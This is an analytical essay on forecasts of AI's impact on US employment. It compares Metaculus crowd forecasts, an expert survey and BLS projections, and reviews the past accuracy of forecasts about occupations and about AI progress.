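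The crowd's and BLS's forecasts for total employment are closer than their opposite signs suggest. BLS's +3.5% lies within the middle half of the crowd's range, so the crowd sees a 25% to 50% chance of growth at least that strong. BLS's projections for lawyers, managers and labourers also lie within the middle half of the crowd's ranges.

The forecasters and the Bureau of Labor Statistics disagree most clearly about software developers. The forecasters give 10% growth less than a one-in-four chance. The Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* bases its projection on demand for AI, security software and connected devices. The forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Software Developers* focus mostly on displacement. Nathan Metzger thinks the occupation is the most immediately at risk and expects it to get no legal protection. Adonis da Silva thinks AI may be excellent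 at software development within two years, but doubts that this would eliminate the job.

Forecasters' disagreement over labourers is about hardware. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Metzger expects several companies to be selling capable warehouse robots before 2030. Yann Riviere responds that replacing seven million workers would take an enormous number of robots. The median forecast is for employment to fall 1.8% by 2030 and 6.5% by 2035, which is consistent with both views.

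These distributions also give a rough idea of how likely Amodei's scenario is. If the labour force grows by 0.33% a year, as Anthropic's economists assume, 10% unemployment in 2030 would leave about 4.5% fewer people in work than in 2025. The forecasters see a 25% chance of a fall of more than 6.2% by 2030, so the chance of a fall of at least 4.5% must be higher. But early retirement, lower immigration or an ordinary recession could also cause such a fall, so the chance that Amodei is right must be lower than the chance of a 4.5% fall from any cause.

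Metaculus also measures how much forecasters disagree. For total employment in 2035, the average participant's distribution is about 6.6 percentage points from the combined one, three times the median predicted decline. For software developers, the distance is about 14 points.

The forecasts also changed considerably between June and December 2026. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the number of developers would grow by more than 25% by 2035. By December, they gave a 25% chance of growth above 5%, though the median had fallen only from −8% to −10%. For lawyers, the median forecast for 2030 rose from −6.9% to −0.5%. New forecasters probably don't explain that change, because only three joined the lawyer question, compared with nineteen for the developer question. A few dozen people produce these medians, and a shift of more than six points in half a year is a reason to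 ignore the decimals.

The forecasters expect pay to rise even where employment falls. Their median forecast is that software developers' hourly pay will be 9.7% higher in 2035 than in 2025, compared with 3% for all employees. These small increases are presumably adjusted for inflation. They expect unemployment among new graduates to reach 7.9% in 2027, 9.5% in 2030 and 10.5% in 2035, nearly double its 2025 level. That would be a serious worsening for young people, but far less than the halving of entry-level employment that Amodei described.

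### How much of the decline comes from AI?

Metaculus' questions are about changes in employment from any cause, but Metaculus argues that AI is the main reason for the changes its forecasters expect. It bases this on the Pro Forecasters' written reasoning, forecasts that assume AI stops improving, and the BLS projections, which it treats as describing a world with little or no AI.

The BLS figure is a poor estimate of employment in a world without AI. Because BLS assumes full employment, its total depends mainly on how many people it expects to want work. The agency notes that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, its method would show higher output and unchanged employment. Anyone who gives some weight to high unemployment in 2035, whether or not AI causes it, will forecast fewer jobs than BLS.

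The comparison has the same weakness for nurses, but in the opposite direction. The crowd expects almost twice the growth that BLS projects, and job losses from AI can't explain that. Some of the difference between the two sets of figures must come from different views of ageing, health spending or immigration. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports partly attribute slower job growth to the recent drop in immigration, and forecasters may weigh that drop differently from BLS.

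The Pros' written reasoning shows that they have AI in mind, but Metaculus picked the quotations, and not all of them point to large losses. One Pro notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made their technology nearly obsolete. Another based the 2030 and 2035 forecasts on a weighted average of the tournament's own questions about total employment, so the forecasts are not fully independent of one another.

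The conditional forecasts are the best evidence because they let forecasters separate the effect of AI progress from other influences. Here is how they compare with BLS projections, whose 2030 figure assumes steady growth over the decade.

| Change in total employment since 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| BLS projection | +1.7% | +3.5% |
| Metaculus, if AI stops improving | +0.9% | +0.7% |
| Metaculus, if the economy grows | −0.4% | −1.2% |
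| Metaculus, with no condition | −0.9% | −2.2% |

The unconditional forecast for 2035 is 5.7 points below the BLS projection. Further AI progress accounts for 2.9 of those points, since forecasters expect −2.2% unconditionally and +0.7% if AI stops improving. About half of the gap would therefore remain even if AI stalled. Some of that remainder may still be due to AI, since firms would keep adopting the systems they already have. The rest could reflect demography or the possibility of a downturn, as forecasters who assume a growing economy expect a decline about one point smaller.

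The estimate of 2.9 points is uncertain. Sixty-one people forecast total employment in 2035 without conditions and 48 forecast it assuming that AI stagnates, so the two medians may differ simply because different people took part. In June the same subtraction gave 1.9 points for 2035 and 0.3 for 2030, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 now. Most of the increase came from forecasters becoming more optimistic about employment if AI stagnates. Metaculus has promised a comparison using the same Pro Forecasters for each question, which would remove the problem of different participants.

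Even a clean comparison would not isolate the effect of AI. If AI stopped improving, investors might pull out of data centres and cause a recession. That would lower employment in the stagnation case and make AI progress look less harmful to jobs than it is.

The Hub also has a chart of the most and least "vulnerable" jobs. Metaculus picks the three occupations with the lowest forecasts for 2035 and the three with the highest, so the chart isn't further evidence that vulnerable jobs will shrink. At the launch, the three lowest averaged −17.2%. On the December figures, software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives average −9.6%.

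### Economists, AI experts and superforecasters

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the larger survey, which collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. Every main question in the survey separates AI progress from its effects. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is a co-author.

The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and continent. Only two of the 69 came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, that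 the researchers had tried to recruit.

The respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
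- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

Under the descriptions of AI progress, an ability counted only if AI could match people's present cost and reliability. The descriptions did not specify whether firms would use it. Economists gave slow progress an average probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. All the groups, including the AI experts, thought rapid progress the least likely.

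The main question about work concerned the labour force participation rate, which stood at 62.6% in January 2025. These are the median forecasts:

| Labour force participation rate | 2030 | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
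| Public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

An ageing population would lower the rate even without AI, so the best measure of AI's effect is the difference between the forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress. Economists' forecasts differ by 2.2 percentage points in 2030, or about 6 million of today's 270 million adults. The difference grows to 4.2 points in 2050, which Karger and colleagues translate into roughly 10 million lost jobs. They warn that the rapid and slow scenarios would differ in other ways too, so the difference is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

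The economists expect very little of this to appear as unemployment. Their median forecast for the unemployment rate in 2030 is 5%, or 6% if progress is rapid. The standard deviation of their combined forecasts, which reflects both their individual uncertainty and their disagreement with each other, is about 2.5 points. Amodei's minimum of 10% is two standard deviations above the median. If the distribution were normal, the chance of unemployment reaching 10% would be 2% to 3%, and a longer upper tail would make it somewhat higher. For people aged 20 to 24, the economists expect 9.5% unemployment, or 11% if progress is rapid.

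Economists do not expect the white-collar share of the labour force to shrink by 2030. On the survey's narrow definition, which covers business and analytical work, that share was 20.4% in 2025. They expect it to be 21% in 2030, or between 20% and 21% if AI progress is rapid. They expect the larger losses in skilled trades and industrial jobs, whose share would drop to 8% by 2050 after rapid progress. Superforecasters and AI experts disagree, and expect the white-collar share to fall to 16% and 18% respectively by 2050 if progress is rapid.

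Any of these forecasts would be easy to check, but the one for labor force participation would be hard to refute. The economists' combined forecast gives an 80% chance that the 2030 rate will be between 56.9% and 65.2%. The annual rate has not been below 60% since the 1960s, and even in April 2020, at the bottom of the pandemic slump, the monthly rate was 60.1%, so almost any plausible result will fall inside that range. Scoring the forecasts for each scenario will require experts to agree on which of the three descriptions came closest to the truth.

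### Forty-three occupation groups

Karger and colleagues asked each respondent to rank ten of the 43 groups in the international classification of occupations by expected employment change between 2025 and 2030, and to mark the point in the ranking where growth turned into decline. They then calculated the share of economists who expected each group to grow.

Economists were most likely to expect growth for personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the military, and least likely to expect it for keyboard clerks, other clerical workers, machine operators and assemblers. Most expected the typical blue-collar group to shrink, while about half or more expected growth in most white-collar groups. When they assumed rapid AI progress, they became slightly more pessimistic about most groups, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

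Karger and colleagues found no relationship between the ranking and a widely used set of scores for exposure to language models. The scores also did not predict which groups' forecasts the economists lowered when they assumed rapid AI progress. This is surprising, since someone who expected AI to reshape employment would presumably expect the most exposed jobs to change first.

The result is weaker than it sounds. The 69 economists each ranked ten groups, so only about 16 judged any one group. If half of those 16 expect growth, the standard error is about 12 percentage points, and noise that large could easily hide a moderate relationship. The share also ignores the size of the change. An occupation that every economist expects to grow by 0.5% scores 100%, while one that two thirds expect to grow by 20% scores 67%. The Metaculus forecasts are therefore more useful as predictions about named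 jobs, even though fewer trained economists may have contributed to them.

Metaculus reports a closer match between its forecasts and exposure scores, with exceptions among both high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. Teachers score high on exposure, but forecasters expect only a mild decline because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers score low because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to replace some of them by 2035. The scores measure only what language models can do, so they don't account for robots or for the demand for human teachers.

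### What do the economists disagree about?

Forecasters can disagree about future employment because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, argued in 2025 that the first explanation is mostly right. Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He argues that forecasters largely share a theory of how automation affects an economy, but sceptics such as Daron Acemoglu apply it to modest AI, while those who expect explosive growth apply it to AI that can do nearly everything, including research.

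Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of their respondents' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread. They used the probability that each economist gave to rapid progress and two sets of forecasts, one unconditional and one assuming rapid progress. They fitted a probability curve to the low, middle and high values in each set.

They then calculated what each economist's forecasts implied for a world without rapid progress. For example, an economist might give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect participation in 2050 to be 58.3% overall and 55.0% after rapid progress. The forecast for all other cases, *m*, then has to satisfy 58.3 = 0.14 × 55.0 + 0.86 × *m*, so *m* is 58.8%. They calculated the spread around that figure in the same way. For some economists this gave a negative variance, which is impossible, so the researchers dropped those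 forecasts, between 11% and 21% of the total depending on the question.

Finally they pooled everyone's forecasts and divided the total variance into four parts. These are the results for economists' forecasts of labour force participation:

| Source of the variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome, given the AI scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome, given the AI scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
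| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The second and fourth rows measure disagreement between economists. For 2050, disagreement about outcomes is about two hundred times larger than disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress. The pattern is similar but weaker for forecasts of economic growth and unemployment. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and very little about how soon it will arrive.

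Economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-average chance forecast slightly lower labor force participation than other economists, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. AI experts' and economists' forecasts of participation in 2050 after rapid progress were also only one percentage point apart, although the AI experts expected annual economic growth of 5.3% and the economists 3.5%.

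The fourth row is tiny partly because of how the calculation works. Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities adds to the variance only to the extent that the scenarios lead to different outcomes. The average economist expects participation to be about four points lower after rapid progress, while the pooled forecasts for 2050 have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The two scenario rows therefore add up to only 3.7% of the variance. Disagreement about AI could hardly have exceeded that share even if one economist in seven had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it would not happen.

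The method also combines slow and moderate progress, the two scenarios whose likelihood economists disagreed about most. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. The calculation counts the effects of that disagreement as disagreement about outcomes. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. For economic growth in 2030, the median forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 points, so a rough calculation puts the misclassified part at about 2% of the variance, compared with 16% for disagreement about outcomes.

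The long horizon is a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the largest disagreements are about 2050. Two economists can agree about 2030 but disagree widely about what AI will be able to do by 2050, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. Disagreement about outcomes makes up 12% of the variance in 2030 and 40% in 2050. The increase could partly reflect different views of later AI progress, but economists may also find the distant future harder to predict.

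Some of the remaining disagreement has causes other than AI. Economists who assume slow progress still expect participation of 59.2% in 2050, while the Congressional Budget Office expects an average of 62.1% for 2046 to 2050. Forecasters can easily disagree about ageing and immigration, and the method can't separate those disagreements from ones about automation.

Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents who chose the same scenario may have pictured different AI, for example with brilliant software but clumsy robots. The researchers think the effect is small because most of the written explanations that departed from the scenario descriptions did so in that direction. The survey may also have missed the people with the most extreme expectations, since only 27 respondents worked at AI companies. Cunningham's claim is partly about the gap between such people and academic economists,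 and a comparison among 69 economists provides little evidence about that gap.

Even in the survey's rapid scenario, which includes AI that compresses years of research into months or days, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050. Someone who expects such AI to produce growth of 30% a year, a figure some economists have discussed, disagrees with the median economist at least partly about economics.

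The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate survey that tracks forecasters' views over three years, provides an early hint that Cunningham is wrong about these groups. In February 2026, its members gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. If Cunningham were right, their economic forecasts should have differed too.

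## How accurate have past forecasts about occupations been?

Many older forecasts about occupations can now be checked, though forecasts for 2030 cannot yet. BLS has published its outlook for individual jobs since 1946, when it produced a careers handbook for returning soldiers, and it now compares its ten-year projections with what happened. Automation researchers have made more dramatic predictions, and some of their deadlines have also passed.

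### How BLS projects an occupation

*How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes how BLS works down from the whole economy to individual occupations. BLS first projects the population, the labour force and GDP. It then estimates how much customers will buy from each industry and how many workers the industry will need to produce it. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations, using a table of current staffing called the National Employment Matrix.

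In 2019, reservation and ticket agents made up 13.9% of workers in scheduled air transport. Suppose the industry has 500,000 workers and BLS projects 550,000 in ten years. If the agents' share stays the same, their number rises from 69,500 to 76,450. If BLS expects online booking to cut the share by a fifth, their number falls to 61,160. So in this example, whether BLS projects growth or decline depends on how it adjusts the share.

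BLS staff make that adjustment by judgement, after studying past trends and new technology. *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, a set of slides Handel prepared while he worked at BLS, gives typical sizes of about 10% for large occupations and mature trends, and 20% to 30% for small occupations or newer trends. Staff can go as far as 50% but do so cautiously. They also distinguish between a technology that works, one that firms have started to use and one that has spread, and they don't change a projection just because a technology has been shown to work.

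According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff use estimates of AI exposure to choose which occupations to research, and they change a projection only when the evidence is convincing. Most of the AI-related changes are in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law. For the economy as a whole, BLS assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, because it has no data on how much AI will raise productivity in one industry compared with another.

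### How the 2014–24 projections turned out

In its April 2026 *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, BLS reports that it correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups over 2014–24. This is only slightly better than predicting growth for all 22 major groups, which would have been right 82% of the time because employment grew in 18 of them. BLS projected that two major groups would shrink, and four did.

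The projections were less accurate about the size of the changes. BLS projected average growth of 6.5%, but the actual figure was 12.9%. It attributes the gap to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic. For 2008–18, BLS had projected that total employment would grow by 10.1%, but it grew by only 6.6%. Because the projections do not account for the business cycle, the accuracy of their totals depends heavily on where in the cycle the decade starts and ends.

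Comparing each occupation's share of employment removes most of that problem. BLS compared its projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its 2014 share. For each of 820 detailed occupations, it measured the gap between the forecast share and the actual 2024 share. The gaps added up to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive forecast. BLS was closer for 475 occupations and the naive forecast for 345.

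The naive forecast of no change misses by the amount of change that occurs, so the mix of jobs also shifted by 21.1 points. Every point that one occupation gains is a point that others lose, so half of that, about 10.5% of jobs, were in different occupations from those implied by the 2014 shares. BLS's projections put about 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation, an error only 7% smaller than the naive forecast's.

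One explanation for the narrow margin is that BLS expects too little change. Heppner (2024) argues in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* that BLS often gets the direction right but that the mix of jobs has changed two to three times as much as it projected. Underestimating change can't be the whole explanation. If BLS had projected every share to move in the right direction but by only a third of the true amount, its total error would have been about 14 points. Its actual error was 19.6 points, so it must also have projected many shares to move the wrong way. Changes to the official job categories probably added to the error, and BLS acknowledges that they make detailed comparisons difficult.

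BLS did better on broad groups, with a total error of 9.6 points against 11.5 for the naive forecast. It missed the share of healthcare practitioners by only 0.04 points, while the naive forecast missed it by 0.55. But about two thirds of BLS's error came from management, sales, office support, and business and finance, which are mostly white-collar jobs of the kind that AI forecasts concern. The share of office and administrative jobs fell by about two points over the decade, and BLS predicted less than a third of that fall.

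An older evaluation of 338 occupations shows how far off projections for single occupations can be. BLS sorted its projections into six bands, from growth much faster than average to decline. Only 87 occupations ended up in the projected band, and another 100 were one band away. Twelve ended up at the opposite end of the scale, either shrinking when BLS had expected them to grow much faster than average, or the reverse.

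### Steep declines

Small occupations barely affect those totals, even when they shrink sharply. Telemarketing jobs fell from about 342,000 in 2008 to 168,000 in 2018, which lowered their share of all employment by only 0.12 percentage points. In 2010, BLS projected that telemarketing jobs would grow 7% over the next decade, although they had fallen 37% between 1999 and 2009. Atalay notes that the number instead fell by almost half. BLS's assumption of full employment may have contributed to the error, because in 2010 it implied a recovery for many occupations that the recession had hit.

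Other shrinking occupations show the same pattern. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), a BLS article by Michael Handel, lists 27 occupations that widely cited books and papers had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. The eight below were chosen because they grew or shrank sharply in at least one of the two decades.

| Occupation | Actual change, 1999–2009 | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
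|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Reporters and news analysts | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Loan officers | +49.0% | +10.1% | −3.5% |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Personal financial advisers | +86.9% | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +22.2% | +49.4% |

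BLS underestimated the fall in all four occupations at the top, each of which had been shrinking for a decade. For the 26 occupations with complete figures, BLS's projections for 2008–18 missed by 15 percentage points on average. Assuming that every occupation would repeat its 1999–2009 growth would have missed by 19. But BLS's advantage comes from the interpreters, financial advisers and loan officers, whose earlier booms could hardly have continued. For the other 23 occupations, BLS missed by 15 points, while assuming repeated growth would have missed by 11. The comparison is rough because the two decades come from different BLS series and the 2009 figures were not yet available when BLS made its projections.

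Over a much longer period, BLS has again been better at ranking occupations than at beating a trend line. Maxim Massenkoff's working paper *How predictable is job destruction?* (2025) compares BLS's outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s with later employment. *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Indicator from Planet Money about the research, reports that BLS got the direction right nearly 70% of the time. The third of occupations with the best outlook grew by an average of 57% over two decades, compared with 12% for the third with the worst. But BLS also made serious mistakes about dying occupations, such as seeing little danger for telegraph operators in the 1940s. A March 2026 labour-market report from Anthropic cites Massenkoff's paper as evidence that BLS's forecasts were right about direction but added little to a simple extension of past trends.

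Forecasts about programmers therefore have the same baseline problem as forecasts about cashiers. The number of programmers fell by 41% in a decade that ended before ChatGPT was released, so a further 25% fall might have nothing to do with AI. The official BLS projection would be a poor baseline for judging that fall, because BLS had expected the earlier decline to nearly stop.

### Missing occupations

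BLS also misses rapid growth, particularly in new kinds of work. Heppner's most striking example is data scientists, whose number grew by 553% when BLS had projected 23%. Part of that growth may come from relabelling, because BLS counted data scientists under other headings until the 2018 revision of the official classification gave them their own category.

*New Frontiers*, a study of jobs in the United States between 1940 and 2018, found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. It also notes that researchers have many ways to estimate which tasks machines will take over but almost no direct measures of the new tasks that appear. A forecaster who adds up the expected losses in today's occupations will therefore tend to overestimate the fall in total employment.

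### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the most influential forecast of automation, estimating that 47% of US jobs were at high risk. They first asked machine-learning experts to judge 70 occupations. The experts marked an occupation as automatable only if they were confident that machines could do all of its tasks, given enough data.

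Frey and Osborne then described every occupation with nine scores from O*NET, a government database of what jobs require. The scores covered abilities they considered hard to automate, such as persuasion, originality, caring for others and manual dexterity. They trained a statistical model to reproduce the experts' 70 judgements from these scores, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of all jobs in 2010.

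The figure is the share of people who work in occupations that resemble those the experts thought machines could take over, "perhaps" within "a decade or two". It isn't a forecast of job losses, because Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. They used BLS's job counts but not its projections, arguing that these assume normal technological progress and leave out breakthroughs.

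Handel's slides raise several objections. The model's test could measure only its agreement with the experts, whose judgements nobody had checked against actual automation. Some results were implausible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that the study seemed to imply that the number of grounds maintenance workers would drop from 1 million to 50,000, at a time when no robots did the job. He was treating a 95% probability of automation as a 95% loss of jobs, as many readers did. Three later studies changed the assumptions and put only about 10% of jobs at high risk.

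Handel (2022) tested the popular reading of the forecast, that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank by 25% or more per decade, a rate that eliminates 44% of an occupation's jobs in two decades. Those occupations held 9% of all jobs in 1999. Only 21 of the 669 occupations he could follow shrank by half or more per decade.

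He then looked at the occupations that writers on automation had singled out. Ten of them, including truck drivers, cleaners, translators and fast-food workers, had been largely untouched by earlier computers, so any decline would have pointed to AI or robots. Their combined employment grew 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, twice as fast as employment overall and faster than the 8.7% BLS had projected. Seventeen others, such as cashiers and tax preparers, were also vulnerable to older software. Their employment grew 2.7%, well below the projected 7.1%. The number of landscapers and groundskeepers, the workers in Brooks's example, was 1.2 million in both 2008 and 2018.

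These results show that the predictions of the 2010s were premature, but they don't rule out later job losses. Handel's figures stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and Frey and Osborne's forecast period of "a decade or two" extends into the early 2030s. Handel also tested a claim about job losses that Frey and Osborne had avoided making.

Atalay found that the occupations Frey and Osborne considered automatable grew significantly more slowly than average between 2010 and 2019. Their scores alone accounted for 18.5% of the variation in growth rates between occupations, compared with 25.6% for BLS's projections. Together the two accounted for about a third, so each added information. However, the scores had a correlation of 0.79 with how routine a job was. Computers had been replacing routine work for decades, so Frey and Osborne may have done well because an old trend continued, rather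 than because they foresaw what AI would do.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known prediction about AI and a single occupation. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten. The shorter deadline passed in 2021 and the longer one in late 2026.

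Like Khosla's warning, Hinton's prediction was about what software could do. But his advice made sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. Radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so a doctor who decided against radiology in 2017 would otherwise have qualified in 2022 at the earliest.

The demand for radiologists has since grown. Deena Mousa's 2025 article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so pay rose by a little under 10% in real terms. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients in 2023, and in 2025 it projected 47,119 by 2055 even with no growth in training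 places. The official classification had no separate category for radiologists in 2016, so the OEWS could not have settled a bet on Hinton's advice at the time.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) uses radiologists as an example of why automating a task differs from automating a job. A radiologist also talks to patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff and writes up findings. Software that reads scans leaves that work in place. If it makes scans quicker or cheaper to read, doctors may order more of them. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

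Radiology is a single case, and people cite it because the prediction failed so visibly, while few mention the successful warnings about telemarketers. The radiology case is good evidence against inferring job losses from a system's performance on one task, but weak evidence about systems that can do most of a job.

### If AI moves faster than earlier technologies

Most of these evaluations cover a stable period. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the mix of occupations in the US changed less between 1990 and 2017 than at any other time in nearly 150 years. Change was far more disruptive from 1940 to 1970, as farm jobs disappeared and clerical work expanded. BLS's cautious adjustments suited the stable period, when even a forecast of no change did almost as well.

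BLS's past projections give some idea of how well it would predict faster change. Bishop and Carter's *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?* criticised BLS's projections for 1990, and Handel later confirmed that the projections for 1978–90 underestimated occupational change by 4.6 percentage points. BLS did much better for 1984–95 and 1988–2000, and Handel concludes that the critics had generalised from one episode of rapid change. That is a fair defence of BLS's overall record, but anyone who expects AI to transform the economy is predicting another such episode. BLS agrees that its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than it has in the past.

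Past rates of decline are still a reason to give the most extreme forecasts a low probability. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, employment in cognitive occupations, which make up most of the workforce, falls by about a fifth in three and a half years. Between 1999 and 2018, only 9% of jobs were in occupations that shrank by as much as a quarter per decade. The scenario would need a decline more than twice as fast, across several times as many workers.

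The reasons technologists overestimated job losses may not all apply to future AI. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because software could do only some of their work. If AI learned to do the rest at a competitive price, their jobs would depend on rising demand, slow adoption and rules that require a human to approve decisions. A forecaster therefore has to say which of these obstacles to job losses AI will remove, and by when.

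Ordinary forecasting errors also limit how much we can learn about AI from a single occupation. BLS's projections for Handel's 26 occupations missed by an average of 15 percentage points over a decade in which AI had little effect on most of them. If employment in one occupation ends up 15 points below its projection in 2035, AI is only one possible explanation. The Metaculus crowd and BLS are about 20 points apart on software developers, which is only slightly more than this average error. Groups of occupations allow a more precise test because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. BLS projected that Handel's occupations together would grow by 7.8% between 2008 and 2018, and they grew by 7.5%.

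## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

BLS built its forecasting record in decades when technology changed at an ordinary pace. Forecasting jobs during rapid AI progress requires predicting both what AI will be able to do and how employers will respond. Since 2022, several groups have made dated forecasts about AI's abilities, and enough of the dates have passed to show which groups underestimated or overestimated the pace of progress.

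### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened on the 38 questions that have come due. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the result that AI later achieved.

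| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For example, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The four AI results probably share one cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language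 models, so they don't show that experts are better forecasters in general.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably better, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly. Employment in an occupation usually changes slowly too, which helps explain why BLS beat a forecast of no change by so little.

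### The expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. The most detailed check on its forecasts is by the writer Benjamin Todd, a panel member, who scored his own answers and compared them with other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He expected the best AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

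The panel also underestimated AI revenue and use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

Checking forecasts before their deadline is biased towards finding that forecasters underestimated progress. If AI has already passed a December forecast by July, that forecast was too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. This bias can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it is a reason to wait for the deadlines before judging the smaller errors.

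Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The institute asked panellists in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, to "technology of the century", such as electricity.

### Tests, revenue and public concern in 2025

People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting AI test results. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most recruited through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, took a survey run by AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

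| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
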